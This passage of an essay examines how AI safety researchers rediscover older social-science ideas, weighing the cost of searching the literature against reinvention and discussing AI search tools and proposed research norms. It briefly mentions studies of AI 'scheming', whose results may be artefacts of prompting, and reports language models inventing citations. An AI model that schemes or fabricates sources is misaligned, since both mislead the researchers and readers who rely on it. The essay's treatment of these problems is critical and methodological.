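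An author who rediscovers a result loses time, and so do readers who build on it without knowing that a better version exists. The people in Krueger's thread about blame, for example, could have started from Young's work.

Rediscovery does more damage when researchers miss the evidence against an idea. A rediscovered theorem is at least true, but someone who rediscovers a plausible hypothesis may not learn that it failed. Researchers had this danger in mind when they compared work on AI "scheming" with attempts to teach language to apes, in a warning reported by Transformer. In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim, who seemed to be forming sentences. Terrace then studied video recordings and concluded that Nim was mostly responding to his teachers' prompts and copying their signs. A researcher who knows this will check whether an AI model's instructions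 suggested the scheme it produced.

### Twenty hours against two hundred

Reading time does compete with thinking time, but how much reading is worth doing depends on the numbers. Suppose that a search for earlier work takes 20 hours and that reinventing an idea wastes 200. If p is the chance that an earlier source exists and q is the chance that the search finds it, the search saves 200pq hours on average. It is worth doing if

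200pq > 20.

If a search always finds an earlier source when one exists, it is worthwhile once the chance that one exists exceeds 10 per cent. If the search finds only half of such sources, that chance has to exceed 20 per cent. For a broad claim about incentives or institutions, the chance is probably well above either figure.

The 200 hours may overstate the waste, because people often understand an idea better after working it out for themselves. If half of that time was useful practice, the threshold for a perfect search rises from 10 to 20 per cent. But readers lose time too. If ten readers each spend 20 hours on a problem that somebody has already solved, and none of the time counts as useful practice, the total loss is 400 hours and the threshold falls to 5 per cent. Authors who consider only their own time will therefore search too little.

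A researcher can search briefly and then stop. Suppose that p, the chance that a source exists, is 10 per cent and that the first two hours of searching would find half of the sources. Those two hours save 10 hours on average, so they are clearly worthwhile. If they turn up nothing, p falls to about 5 per cent, and even a perfect search would then save only about 10 hours, which doesn't justify spending the other 18. The participant who objected to endless reading was right, but skipping the search altogether would also be a mistake.

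Waiting for commenters to supply the source is a poor substitute. It helps later readers, but the author has already spent the 200 hours, and it works only if someone who knows the source happens to read the post. An AI safety forum regular corrected Carlier and Davidson's claim about agency rents, but nobody in Krueger's thread mentioned Young.

Some safety researchers also cite urgency. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel "We can't be standing around writing." But a close deadline makes every hour more valuable, both the 200 wasted hours and the 20 spent searching. Urgency is a better argument against slow publication, since a journal article published after the deadline comes too late to help.

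### Searching with AI

AI tools have made the search much less work, though early ones were unreliable. In a February 2026 study in *Nature*, Akari Asai and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o invented 78 to 90 per cent of its citations when they asked it about recent research. Their own system, OpenScholar, retrieves passages from a store of 45 million papers and writes its answer from them. Its citations were about as accurate as those of human experts.

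A mistake in October 2025 showed how useful such literature searches had become. An OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list of these problems, explained that "open" meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other mathematicians had already published. The claim of discovery was embarrassing, but the search was still impressive because Bloom, a specialist, had missed all ten solutions.

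Other results from the same period were less encouraging. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research proposals. The experts judged that 24 per cent of the proposals paraphrased or borrowed heavily from existing work, and the automatic checkers that Gupta and Pruthi tried were inadequate for detecting this. In January 2026 the company GPTZero reported about 100 invented citations in some 50 papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted. The researchers who wrote those papers had evidently not checked that the cited works existed.

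Together these results suggest that an AI search is good at finding sources but cannot establish that an idea is new. The results come mostly from mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences. Much of the older social science is in books, such as Turner's on disasters, which a search of open-access papers may miss. Today's models are considerably better than the ones in these studies, but an author still has to read the source.

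An AI search can be worth doing even if it misses most earlier sources. If it takes one hour, including the time to check what it finds, and catches 40 per cent of earlier sources, it is worth doing once the chance of an earlier source exceeds 1.25 per cent. It also makes differences in vocabulary less of a problem, because an author can describe an idea in ordinary words and ask which economists or sociologists have studied it. Krueger and his commenters had no reliable tool of this kind in 2023, but lack of time is no longer a good reason to skip a first search before announcing a new theory of incentives in late 2026.

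### Confirmation, translation and absent social scientists

A second defence is that when people reach the same idea independently, this is some evidence that the idea is right. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and people who think hard about the subject are three times as likely to reach it if it is true as if it is false. When one person reaches it, the chance that it is true rises to 75 per cent. When another reaches it independently, the chance rises to 90 per cent.

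Independent rediscovery supports an idea only if the two people would not have made the same mistake. Many people conclude on their own that a heavy object falls faster than a light one even without air, and their agreement is no evidence for it. Economists and safety researchers who both assume a perfectly rational agent may likewise agree because of that assumption. Rediscovery also can't count as confirmation until somebody notices that the two ideas are the same. Merton was right that repeated discovery is normal, but an author who finds and cites the earlier source gives readers more evidence than one who never looks.

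Safety researchers can also say that they translate old ideas for people who can use them. An engineer at an AI company is probably more likely to read a forum post by Christiano than an article on contract theory. The Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation close to LessWrong, renamed some psychological techniques to make them easier to grasp. Its "murphyjitsu" is a version of the pre-mortem, an exercise in which people imagine their plan has failed and ask why.

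One of the examples in *What wheels do EAs and rationalists reinvent*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows what translation can add. LessWrong users speak of "conservation of expected evidence", which means that if seeing some evidence would make you more confident of a hypothesis, not seeing it must make you less confident. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E).

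If a hypothesis H has a probability of 30 per cent, evidence E has a probability of 40 per cent, and observing E would raise the probability of H to 60 per cent, then the absence of E must lower it to 10 per cent. A participant pointed out that this follows from the law of iterated expectations, a standard result in probability theory that the original post did not mention. Another replied that the writer had surely not rediscovered the law from first principles, so this was at worst "rebranding the wheel". Readers can learn from the new name how to use the law when they reason about evidence. But one sentence giving the old name would have let them look up the general version without making the post less clear.

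One participant in the same thread explained why such attributions get left out. Rationalist terms are so memorable, the participant wrote, that it is often hard to recall the academic ones, even for ideas first learned elsewhere. Translating an idea for a new audience therefore justifies renaming it, but not omitting the original name. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield translated contract theory for AI researchers and still cited the original work.

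The last defence is that social scientists were slow to study AI, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe said in 2019. Carlier and Davidson, for example, found that economists had hardly examined principals who reason less well than their agents. This defence is a good reply to anyone who complains that safety researchers did not wait for social scientists, because a computer scientist's rough account of an important problem is better than none.

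A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum thread made a similar point about human extinction, which critics had said insurers and disaster planners already covered. The participant looked into both fields and found plans for regional disasters, but not for ones that might kill everybody. Insurers have little reason to plan for an event that no policyholder would survive. Another participant thought this went too far, since governments and academics had studied nuclear winter and asteroids in some depth.

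But an older work does not have to mention AI to be useful. Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote about builders and teachers, and their advice on bonuses still applies to reward models. Social scientists' lack of interest in AI explains why nobody had applied their theories to it, but doesn't justify safety researchers leaving those theories out. The defence would also be weaker if Hadfield-Menell's story is accurate, because the community would then have driven away an interested economist and could hardly blame others for staying away.

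### Remedies

In *Publish or perish*, Krueger recommended writing for academics. When he had urged people outside universities to submit their work to machine learning venues, they told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were too busy. He suggested that they learn or hire help, and that funders pay only for work that academics could follow. He also suspected that staying out of journals protected people from competition, since anyone who wanted to enter their area had to talk to them. A commenter thought it more likely that they disliked formatting papers and answering referees.

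One critic of the proposal estimated that aiming for machine learning conferences would cut some people's research output by half or more. That is a lot of research to give up just to avoid an occasional rediscovery, though publication has other benefits. Another commenter, who had helped expand forum material into the paper on variants of Goodhart's law, said the work took substantial rewriting but was clearly worthwhile.

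Safety researchers have partly taken Krueger's advice. A commenter on his post later reported "significant movement in this direction" over two years, and Krueger co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment that appeared at ICML. In an interview, *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, he said that machine learning researchers and people who work on existential safety fail to understand each other's perspectives. Publishing at conferences like ICML may help with this. It will help less with the rediscovery of social science, because most referees there know machine learning and could easily miss an idea from Young or Ostrom. Sending a draft to one political scientist would take much less effort and be more likely to work. Carlier and Davidson learned a good deal by asking economists.

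Transformer ends its article on insularity by urging safety researchers to engage with people outside their own circle and earn their trust. The advice is sensible but includes no procedure that a laboratory or forum could adopt. The user who started the Effective Altruism Forum thread proposed something more practical, a public spreadsheet that would match the community's terms with academic ones and cite papers on each. Another user warned that spreadsheets almost always go out of date once their owner loses interest, and recommended a wiki. Such a list would help most with renamed ideas, since a reader could look up "robust agent-agnostic process" and find Olson, but it would not help an author whose idea had no name yet.

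The most detailed proposal is *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026), which sets out eight principles for anyone who claims to have made AI safer. Under these principles, researchers should, among other things, register their plans in advance, report failures, let independent teams try to break their results, and keep a public list of what they do not know. The requirements grow stricter as more depends on the claim, so an exploratory essay has to meet only a few.

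Navaie tried out measures of current practice on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to refute its main claim. Because the sample is very small, the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie was also the only person to score the papers.

The code credits Merton, Perrow, Turner and Leveson, but none of its eight principles requires a researcher to look for earlier work. The closest is a call for "cross disciplinary audits". A researcher could follow the whole code and still present Ridgway's findings about performance measures as new. Journals could close this gap by asking authors who claim novelty to state which fields they searched, which search terms they used and how long they spent.

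Navaie recognises that a laboratory adopting the code on its own would take on burdens that its competitors avoided, and suggests that conferences, funders or regulators should require it of everyone. Funders might also set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. Navaie calls the code an unvalidated proposal and plans four stages of testing, the last of which is a trial with a conference, funder or laboratory.
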